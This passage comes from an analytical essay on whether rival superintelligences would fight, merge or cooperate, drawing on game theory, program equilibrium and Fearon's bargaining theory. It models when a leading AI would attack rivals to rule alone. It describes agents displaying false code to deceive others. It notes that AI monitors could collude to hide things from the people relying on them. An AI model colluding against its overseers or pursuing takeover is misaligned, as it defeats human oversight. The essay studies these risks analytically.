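Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to them. If the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, A is certain to win. Someone who expected a lag of months, but attacks and defences that took only days, might give those cases a probability of 92%. A might still win in the other 8%, where the attack takes longest, so its chance of winning is at least 92%. In another example, the average times are 15 days for the lag, 3 for the defence and 30 for the attack.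 B is then ready an average of 12 days before A's attack, and with the modest spread they assume around each figure, A's chance of ending up alone is about 0.3%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, because of how cyberattacks work. If B's software has 100 flaws, and A and B each have time to find only one, B has a one in a hundred chance of finding and fixing the flaw that A will use. If both have time to find all 100, B can fix them all and A has no way in. The advantage may therefore shift from the attacker to the defender as both sides put in more effort.

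Even then, B has to install its fixes in time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, worked out attacks on six recent versions of Firefox by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers couldn't repeat it with Chrome. The Firefox result suggests that publishing a fix before everyone has it can help an attacker work out an attack sooner.

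### When an attack would be worth the risk

An agent that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose A values victory at 10, leaving B alone at 4 and a failed attack at 2. If A thinks an attack would succeed with probability *p*, it attacks when 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is more than 4, or when *p* is above 0.25. If B could retaliate so severely that failure was worth −20 to A, *p* would have to be above 0.8. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

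That conclusion weakens if A doesn't know it is the leader. Its attack is then less likely to work, and a rival may already be attacking it, so defence looks better. Having more rivals also weakens the conclusion, because A has to defeat all of them to end up alone. If A had a 92% chance against each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating them all would be about 43%.

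The model also assumes that the agents do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that A would still gain from attacking after B made concessions, so B has no reason to make any. If A and B could make binding deals, including a merger, both might prefer a deal to a race.

### Would a small lead grow?

In the simple model, the pattern of A's growth during takeoff makes no difference. Bostrom argued in 2014 that this pattern could be decisive. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. If A reaches human level six months before B, A becomes strongly superintelligent when B is still three months away from driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pattern would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on the two sides'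 relative abilities, as it does in most models of war.

Whether A pulls further ahead of B depends on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose an AI's capability *x* grows at a rate proportional to *x* raised to the power *r*. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of A's capability to B's stays constant. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of six months, A is always twice as capable as B. If capability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would amount to 13 doublings, and A would be about 8,000 times as capable.

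If *r* is above 1, the ratio grows until some physical limit stops it. If *r* is below 1, returns diminish and the ratio shrinks toward 1. When *r* is one half, capability grows roughly with the square of time. A six-month lead then makes A four times as capable as B one year after A started, but only 11% more capable after ten years.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect many agents. Each time developers have cut a language model's errors by the same proportion, they have had to multiply the computing power they use. Training a successor takes months, so a leader may complete only a few rounds of improvement before a close rival completes them too. New chips and power stations take even longer. An AI might avoid some of these delays if it could learn new skills without retraining, or improve the ordinary software around its central model. Nobody has measured *r* for a system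 that improves itself without human help, so runaway growth remains possible.

Greater capability may also bring less power than one would expect. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that many problems require steeply more computation as they get larger. If predicting a rival one step further ahead takes ten times the computation, a thousandfold advantage in computing power allows only three more steps. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need an overwhelming advantage to be safe from being outwitted. But he allows that an agent that gained a large temporary lead by luck might make it permanent before the others caught up.

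B could also look for allies. Suppose A controls 40% of the world's resources and five rivals control 12% each. A can beat any one of them, but together they have 60%, and each can see that A may attack it next. Waltz expected states to join the weaker coalition for much the same reason. The rivals may also be able to stop A without matching its power. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that the means to block a would-be ruler usually take less time to develop than the means to rule, and notes that the United States did not gain control of the world when it alone had atomic bombs.

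But history may be a poor guide here. Wu summarises Bostrom's argument that large human organisations lose efficiency because their members pursue their own interests, whereas the parts of an AI could all share one goal. If internal disloyalty has helped keep any state from ruling the world, a singleton would be easier to establish without it.

### The race in late 2026

No developer had a clear lead in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported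 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top by November 17.

The ranking of models can also change with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Models that anyone can download were further behind, and Mantell and Stewart put them six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

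AI research is speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

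The figure of 1.4 could have explanations other than Anthropic pulling away from its competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestions that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

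The close race is some evidence that there would be several superintelligences, but the outcome also depends on how the lag between them compares with the time needed to attack and to defend. If an attack takes six days and a defence takes three, a lead of more than three days is enough for the attack to succeed before a rival can defend itself, and no benchmark can detect so small a gap. If an attack takes a year, even a six-month lead may not be enough. Nobody can measure these times yet, because the systems don't exist. Hong tested six current models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

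METR's estimate doesn't determine *r* either, because the pace of progress could double through a one-off improvement in researchers' tools or in the early stages of runaway growth. Faster progress also doesn't necessarily favour the leader. If every developer doubled its pace, a gap that used to take six months to close would take three.

### Two agents that replace themselves with one

A and B might instead build a joint successor, hand over everything they control and shut down. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi tells us what form the successor's goals would take. Suppose that its preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that it prefers one plan to another whenever A and B both do. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

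*w* × A's utility + (1 − *w*) × B's utility,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1.

In the original border game, the successor can choose any cell of the table. Mutual respect is worth 3 to it whatever *w* is, because A's and B's utility functions both assign it 3. Giving all the territory to A's cause is worth 5*w*, giving it all to B's is worth 5(1 − *w*), and having both sides seize territory is worth 1. The successor therefore chooses mutual respect if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. A and B escape the prisoner's dilemma because, after merging, they are no longer separate players who could defect. If *w* were above 0.6, the successor would give all the territory to A's cause, which is worth 0 by B's utility function. B would refuse such a merger, since it gets 1 even if both defect.

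Harsanyi's sum assumes that A and B agree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if they disagree, both can prefer a successor whose weights change to one whose weights are fixed. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. A successor following such a policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. Whenever it observes something, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation, so the party that predicts better gains influence.

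Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and a probe is about to report whether a distant planet has water. A thinks water is 90% likely and B thinks it is 10% likely, and the answer has no effect on the border payoffs. A successor with fixed weights would choose mutual respect, which gives each of them 3. Under Critch's rule, a report of water would multiply A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.1. A would then have 90% of the total weight, and the successor would give everything to A's cause. If the probe reported no water, B's cause would get everything.

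Before the report, A and B each put their own chance of getting 5 at 90%, which is worth 4.5 on average. Both therefore prefer this policy to a guaranteed 3, although their estimates cannot both be right. They have in effect bet their territory on the report, and their payoffs now add up to 5 instead of 6.

Critch assumes that A and B each know what the other believes and still disagree. If they came to agree, every observation would multiply both weights equally, so the ratio between the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum. They might come to agree if they pooled what they knew, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) suggests that several AI systems might decide to share their models of the world as well as negotiate a common utility function. If they kept disagreeing, a forecaster would need to know both the starting weights and what the successor was going to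 observe.

### What could prevent a merger

Each side would have to verify that the other was handing over everything. A and B could build the successor at a site that both monitored and transfer their resources in stages, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one stage. But B cannot check for a weapon that it has never thought of, and A may not want to reveal one that works only as a surprise. If A and B are supposed to finish by shutting down at the same moment, one that secretly keeps running might also be able to seize control of the successor.

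The weights are a separate problem, because Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that they exist but doesn't determine their values. Utility numbers have no natural unit. If we multiply all of A's payoffs by ten, A's behaviour stays the same, but A's wishes count ten times as much in an equally weighted sum. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until A and B agree on a scale. They would have to bargain over the weights, and a party that could do well without a deal could presumably demand more. That gives both a reason to arm before they merge, which wastes some of the resources the merger was supposed to save.

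A merger might still be worthwhile if the alternative were a long and destructive conflict. But these difficulties are reasons to doubt that rational agents would merge as soon as they met.

### How copying changes the number of players

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) asked how anyone could tell superintelligent minds apart if they could "fuse and subdivide with enormous speed". He later suggested counting agents by their final goals, which works well in some cases. If a superintelligence A wants as many digits of pi as possible and makes a thousand copies of itself, the copies all want the same thing and have no reason to fight over territory. But if A's goal is for A to control the territory, each copy may take "A" to mean itself, which would make the copies rivals even though they run the same program.

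Copies that do share a goal may still fail to act as one. Takahashi notes that distant copies cannot both respond quickly to an event and consult one another first. He cites a computer science theorem which implies that a network whose parts lose contact cannot both keep all its copies of the data consistent and keep answering every request. Suppose that B attacks one of two copies of A that are a light-hour apart. The copy under attack would have to wait at least two hours for the other's advice, or act without it and risk clashing with the other's plans. A forecaster who treated the two copies as a single player would get their behaviour wrong, even though their interests never conflicted.

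A partial merger can make two agents one player in some games and two in others. If A and B pool their defences but keep separate territories, they are one player against an outside attacker but two when they divide what they have captured. Alliances between states work similarly.

How we should count superintelligences also depends on why we are counting them. Ten copies of one program probably share the same flaws, so an attack that defeats one may defeat them all. A's chance of ending up alone could therefore be close to 92% against ten copies, compared with 43% against ten independent rivals. If two agents divided resources equally per head, A could raise its share from a half to three quarters by splitting into three. Rules that depend on a headcount would therefore need some way to stop agents from multiplying.

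### Which world is easier to predict?

Bostrom's track hypothesis suggests that a singleton would be easier to predict. In the 1997 essay, Bostrom argues that better technology makes agents more able to get what they want, and that they will be able to reshape their everyday desires to fit their deepest values. If influential agents hold only a few such values, there may be only a few states in which the world can settle. The argument looks strongest for a singleton, because it has only one set of goals to satisfy and no rival to obstruct it. Someone who knew that a singleton wanted to calculate digits of pi could predict that it would eventually use most of the matter within its reach to do so.

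That prediction depends on knowing the goals in advance. Bostrom's example goals include the greatest total pleasure, religious experience and maximal reproduction, which would lead to very different worlds. If the singleton came from a merger, a forecaster would also need to know how much weight it gave each party's goals.

Even complete knowledge of several agents' goals may not be enough to predict the outcome. Hibbard expects that AI systems serving different people would compete, and that the outcome would be "very difficult to predict" but would certainly depend on those people's values. Takahashi expects a network of interdependent AI systems to be unpredictable as a whole once the agents or the links between them are complex enough.

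The number of agents matters, however. An economist can often predict the price in a market with thousands of sellers without knowing anything about each one, because any seller who charges much more than the cost of production loses customers. With two sellers, the price depends on what each expects the other to do. A handful of superintelligences may therefore be harder to predict than one or a million, especially if competition among a million would determine the outcome regardless of what they wanted.

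A world of many agents is also easier to predict in one respect if nobody knows the agents' goals in advance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that one AI system in ten shares human values, and use the example to argue that several agents would be safer for people. A singleton then has a one in ten chance of sharing those values, and the whole future depends on whether it does. Among a thousand independently built systems, the number that shared them would almost certainly be between 70 and 130. A forecaster would know roughly which goals the population contained, but not how much each group would get, because that depends on the interactions that Hibbard considers very hard to foresee.

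## What changes if the agents can read one another's code?

In the border game, A and B each choose without seeing what the other will do. People are usually in this position too, because they can't inspect one another's brains, but one machine may be able to read the program that makes another's decisions. In 1997 Yudkowsky suggested that two superintelligences might arrange to reason in provably identical ways and so have no need for game theory. Economists had already published a simple version of this idea in the 1980s. Their version lets A and B cooperate by changing the game they play, so game theory still applies.

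### A game between programs

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs.

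The simplest way to cooperate is to submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. If A and B both submit it, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's CliqueBot defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. At least three people arrived at this program independently or nearly so. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, before Tennenholtz used it.

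CliqueBot works because B can no longer change its action without also changing A's. In the original game, B could switch to defecting and collect 5 while A still cooperated. In the program game, B can defect only by submitting different code, and A's program reads that code before it acts.

But CliqueBot is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Oesterheld gave similar examples in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). One designer might type an extra space, or write the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two superintelligences from rival developers would be very unlikely to submit identical code unless they had agreed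 on it beforehand.

Looser comparisons of the text are easy to exploit. As Oesterheld remembered it, many programs in an early tournament searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate too.

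Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is much less obvious. A's program needs a proof about B's program, whose behaviour depends on whether it finds a proof about A's, and so on. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

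The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Kurt Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove this only about statements that it can prove anyway.

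The argument for two FairBots goes as follows.

1. A's program cooperates if there is a proof that B's will, and B's cooperates if there is a proof that A's will. Anyone can establish both facts by reading the code.
2. Let M be the statement "both programs cooperate". A proof of M would contain a proof that A's program cooperates and a proof that B's does.
3. If such a proof existed, each program would find what it was searching for and cooperate, which would make M true. So the system can prove that if M is provable, then M is true.
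4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove M.
5. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline why step 4 works. Logicians can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S is provable. From this and S, it can prove that both programs cooperate, and by step 3 they do. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. That is what S asserts, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

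Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2014 paper, which credits the result for FairBot to Vladimir Slepnev. The paper's proofs assume the programs can search without limit, which no real program can do. Critch later showed that two FairBots still cooperate when each has a limit on the length of the proofs it considers, provided the limits are high enough. The limits do not have to be equal.

Small differences in what a program searches for can reverse the result. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with high enough limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot never exploits anyone and so seems friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same five steps with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings should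 first replace rules like CupodBot's with rules like FairBot's.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. If agents like PrudentBot were common, unconditional cooperators would score poorly.

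### Cooperation by simulation

A's program could run B's program and copy the result, instead of proving what B's program will do. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple remedy. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

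When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance *e* of ending the chain by cooperating. Each level above it then copies that cooperation, so both programs end up cooperating. Each program needs an average of (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations, which is 9 if *e* is 0.1.

Now suppose that A submits Oesterheld's program and B submits one that always defects. With probability *e*, A's program cooperates at once and B gets 5. Otherwise A's program sees B's defect in the simulation and defects too, and B gets 1. On average B gets

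5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*,

which is less than 3 if *e* is below one half. With *e* at 0.1, B would get 1.4 by always defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. If B's program cooperates with probability *q*, and behaves independently in the simulation and in the real game, B's average payoff is

1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*².

When *e* is 0.4, B gets about 3.02 by cooperating five times out of six, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Full cooperation is B's best reply only if *e* is at most one third. This limit depends on the payoffs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to two thirds.

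The same note shows that designers do not have to agree on a method. FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with them, and they with it, if it allows for the simulating program's small chance of cooperating with a defector. CliqueBot and these three programs defect against each other, except that the simulating program occasionally cooperates. Two superintelligences that had never communicated could therefore cooperate if each chose one of the more robust designs.

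### Many equilibria instead of one

A and B could also submit programs that ignore their input and always defect. If B does this, A can do no better than to defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, even though reading each other's code gives the agents a way to cooperate.

Reading one another's code also makes many other outcomes possible. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. It says that any average payoffs the players could produce by some combination of strategies are equilibrium payoffs of the program game, if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the border game that guaranteed amount is 1, which a player gets by defecting against a defector.

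Suppose A's program cooperates 60% of the time and B's always cooperates, but each defects if the other is not the program they agreed on. A averages 3.8 and B averages 1.8. B has no reason to submit a different program, since A's would then always defect and leave B with at most 1. Even if A cooperated only a third of the time, B would average exactly 1 and could not gain by switching, while A would average 4.33. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) notes that patient players who meet repeatedly face a similarly wide range of equilibria.

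Transparency could double or triple the agents' payoffs, but it makes the outcome harder to predict. When A and B could not read each other's code, someone who knew the payoffs could predict that both would defect. Now the same person can predict only that each will get at least 1.

A player also cannot solve the problem by finding the best program. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. They do not expect such arbitrary opponents to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program that avoids this difficulty.

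### How much do the agents need to see?

So far each program has received the other's exact code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) studies agents with only partial information about that code. In its model, a program receives a probability for each program that its opponent might have submitted. With full transparency, all the probability is on the program the opponent submitted. With no transparency, the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits, so the players are back in the original game.

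The first analysis assumes full transparency. Its main set contains eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, CupodBot, several programs that run simulations, and DupocBot, a FairBot with limited search. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one group both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which the players choose among three programs at random, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and receive an average payoff of 1.5 each. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

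Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. For example, a few FairBots among unconditional defectors lose nothing, because they defect against the defectors, and they gain whenever they meet one another, which may help explain why cooperation spreads. The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When the researchers added two programs, each designed to defect against one particular opponent, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

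With partial transparency, the outcome changed abruptly at a threshold. The researchers measured transparency as the share of a player's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When those programs received information about their opponents' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5 the threshold was 0.14, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

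Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. These figures come from eight hand-picked programs, so we can't infer much from them about where a threshold would lie for superintelligences. But they show that agents may be able to cooperate without knowing everything about each other, and that a slight loss of transparency could end their cooperation.

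Duclaux and colleagues don't see more cooperation as necessarily good, because they are concerned with AI systems that check one another's work. Two such systems could "cooperate" by agreeing to hide something from the people who rely on them.

They also worked out what FairBot does when it meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022. The two programs are mirror images, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one gives the other. The same exchange turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With our payoffs, CupodBot, the more trusting program, gets 0 and FairBot gets 5.

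Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified these results in a formalisation of about 159,000 lines, most of which Claude models wrote. But some pairings remain unresolved. For example, nobody yet knows whether FairBot will cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, even though we can see the code of both programs. The other program will cooperate, but FairBot can prove this only by proving that a certain search fails. Whether such a proof fits within FairBot's limit depends on an open problem about how long certain proofs of consistency have to be.

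### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All of this assumes that the program B shows A is the one that will make B's decision. If B can show A a FairBot while running a program that always defects, B gets 5 if A believes it. A has no reason to believe it, so both defect.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. If both players can do this, and neither chooses its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game's equilibria in which neither player chooses its action at random. In the border game, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

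If A tests B's program instead of reading it, B can write one that behaves well in the tests and defects in the real encounter. The tests deter B only if its program cannot distinguish them from the real encounter.

The check does not have to be perfect, though. Suppose A detects a switched program with probability *d*, and defects when it does. If B cheats, it gets an average of 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, which is less than the 3 it gets from honest cooperation if *d* is above one half. If lone defection were worth 21 instead of 5, A would have to catch B more than nine times in ten to deter cheating.

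A and B might build the machine that runs both programs at a site they both monitor, as they might do with a joint successor. They would then need to verify that it controlled everything that mattered. B's program could order B's forces to respect the border while a second, hidden machine ordered them across it. A program game treats each player as a single program whose output determines the player's actions, and a superintelligence spread over many sites may not fit that description.

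Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their first reason is that the model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

### Reading and running a large mind

Even if B shares its true code, A may not be able to understand it. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned numerical weights rather than instructions someone wrote. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network. Even in principle, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave, a consequence of Rice's theorem, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point to in *Policy-Conditioned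 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

That limit applies to arbitrary programs, but an agent that wants others to understand it can write an unusually clear one. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents express their strategies as readable source code, which language models can then interpret approximately. Researchers have begun to test language models in games of this kind. A superintelligence could use a short program that anyone could analyse to make its decisions about the border, but it would still have to convince the other side that it would obey that program.

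Proofs may not have to deliver certainty, either. Critch and colleagues analyse a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least a given probability, and then cooperates with the same probability. If that probability is 95%, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time. They also argue that their results depend on an agent's ability to represent and reason about its own reasoning, which they expect general intelligences to have. That is plausible, but nobody has proved a version of Löb's theorem for the less formal ways neural networks reach conclusions.

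A can simulate B without understanding it at all, but this can take a lot of computation, roughly as much as B would use to make its decision. If *e* is 0.1, Oesterheld's program runs an average of 9 nested simulations, and about one time in eight it needs at least 20. A smaller *e* gives defectors less but makes the chain of simulations longer. At 0.01, a defector gets only 1.04, and the chain averages 99 simulations.

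The problem is worse with three players. Each simulation has to simulate two others with probability 1 − *e*, so on average it starts 2 − 2*e* new ones. If *e* is 0.1, that is 1.8 new simulations for each old one, or about 357 at the tenth level, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra". The simplest design therefore does not extend to larger groups, but *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* gives programs that are certain to finish even with more than two players.

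Searching for proofs can take even more computation. If a program tries every possible string of symbols in order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that two FairBots could avoid this and finish almost at once by first trying the known proof of their own cooperation. The more the two programs differ, the less likely a proof prepared in advance is to work.

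### When it pays to stay hidden

In 1997, Hanson expected advanced agents to get better at hiding their plans behind "firewalls". Program games give agents a reason to remove those firewalls. FairBot cooperates only with opponents it can analyse, so an agent whose code is too tangled to follow gets a payoff of 1, while a readable one would get 3. Critch and colleagues suggest that a population containing such programs might reward readable code more widely, but they leave the conditions for this as an open problem.

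Players have an incentive to hide their code instead when their interests are directly opposed. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms hide how their algorithms work because trading is usually close to zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, if B's program always showed heads, A could read it and win every round. B could safely publish a program that showed heads at random half the time, but not the location of its weapons or the worst deal it would accept.

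Agents might handle such secrets by disclosing them conditionally. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, letting what each player's program reveals depend on the other player's program. This helps if each agent fears being the only one to disclose, but not if one of them would be worse off when both do.

Being the only agent to read the other's code can also be dangerous. If A fixes and publishes its program first, B has to choose its best reply. A could publish a program that cooperates slightly more than a third of the time if B always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. B would then get barely more from always cooperating than the payoff of 1 it would get from mutual defection. B might therefore prefer not to read A's program. Agents can also use this kind of commitment to make threats.

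Hanson's forecast is therefore compatible with the case for transparency in what it says agents want, since an agent could want to be open about how it will treat the border and secretive about everything else. The two still conflict over what agents can believe, because the better B becomes at presenting a false image, the harder it is for A to trust the code that B displays. This is true even when B is sincere and both would gain from being understood. A would have to get better at inspecting code as B gets better at deception, at least enough to catch a switched program more than half the time.

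## Would superintelligences fight or settle?

In the border game, A and B could only respect the border or seize what lay across it. They might also agree to move the border, which makes war harder to explain, because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If A and B could foresee how a war would end, they could divide the territory that way without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fail to do this, and people who study conflict between AI systems often start from his answer.

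### Why there should always be a deal

Suppose the territory is worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both sides than war.

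In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *a* and *b*, these splits run from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. This bargaining range is *a* + *b* wide, so some deal beats fighting whenever war costs anything. A's strength shifts the range but doesn't remove it. If A were 90% likely to win, both sides would still prefer a split that gave A between 0.8 and 1. Even when A expects to gain more from war than it would cost, A could gain still more by threatening war and then settling, so the expected gain doesn't by itself explain why A would fight.

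Fearon's argument assumes that A and B can divide the territory finely and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a deal exists even without these assumptions. A and B could hold a lottery that gave A everything with probability 0.6, which would offer them the same chances as a war without the destruction. Mafia bosses have apparently used such lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of the lottery still has its army, and may prefer fighting to handing over the prize.

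### Why each side overstates its strength

A and B may fight because they disagree about who would win. If A gives itself an 80% chance and B gives itself a 60% chance, A will refuse any share below 0.7 and B any share below 0.5, so no split satisfies both. But Fearon argues that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Since war would harm both, they seem to have good reason to share what they know.

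They also have a reason to lie. Suppose B may have a secret weapon, and A's chance of winning is 0.6 if B doesn't have it and 0.4 if B does. Without the weapon, B expects 0.3 from war and will let A take up to 0.7. With it, B expects 0.5 and will let A take no more than 0.5. A has to make a single final demand. It can ask for 0.5, which B will accept in either case, or for 0.7, which will start a war if B has the weapon. That war would be worth 0.3 to A. If A thinks B has the weapon with probability 0.25, the larger demand is worth

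0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

on average. This is better than a certain 0.5, so A asks for 0.7 and accepts a one in four risk of war.

B could prevent the war by announcing that it has the weapon, if A believed the announcement. But B would make the same announcement without the weapon, because being believed would raise its share from 0.3 to 0.5. A therefore ignores what B says, even when it is true. If B made the demands and A might have the weapon, A would have the same reason to exaggerate.

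Showing the weapon would be more convincing, but might make it useless. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were sure they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not just tell Russia how good its army was, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. States can also mobilise troops or take other risks that a bluffer would avoid, but these signals persuade partly because they make war more likely.

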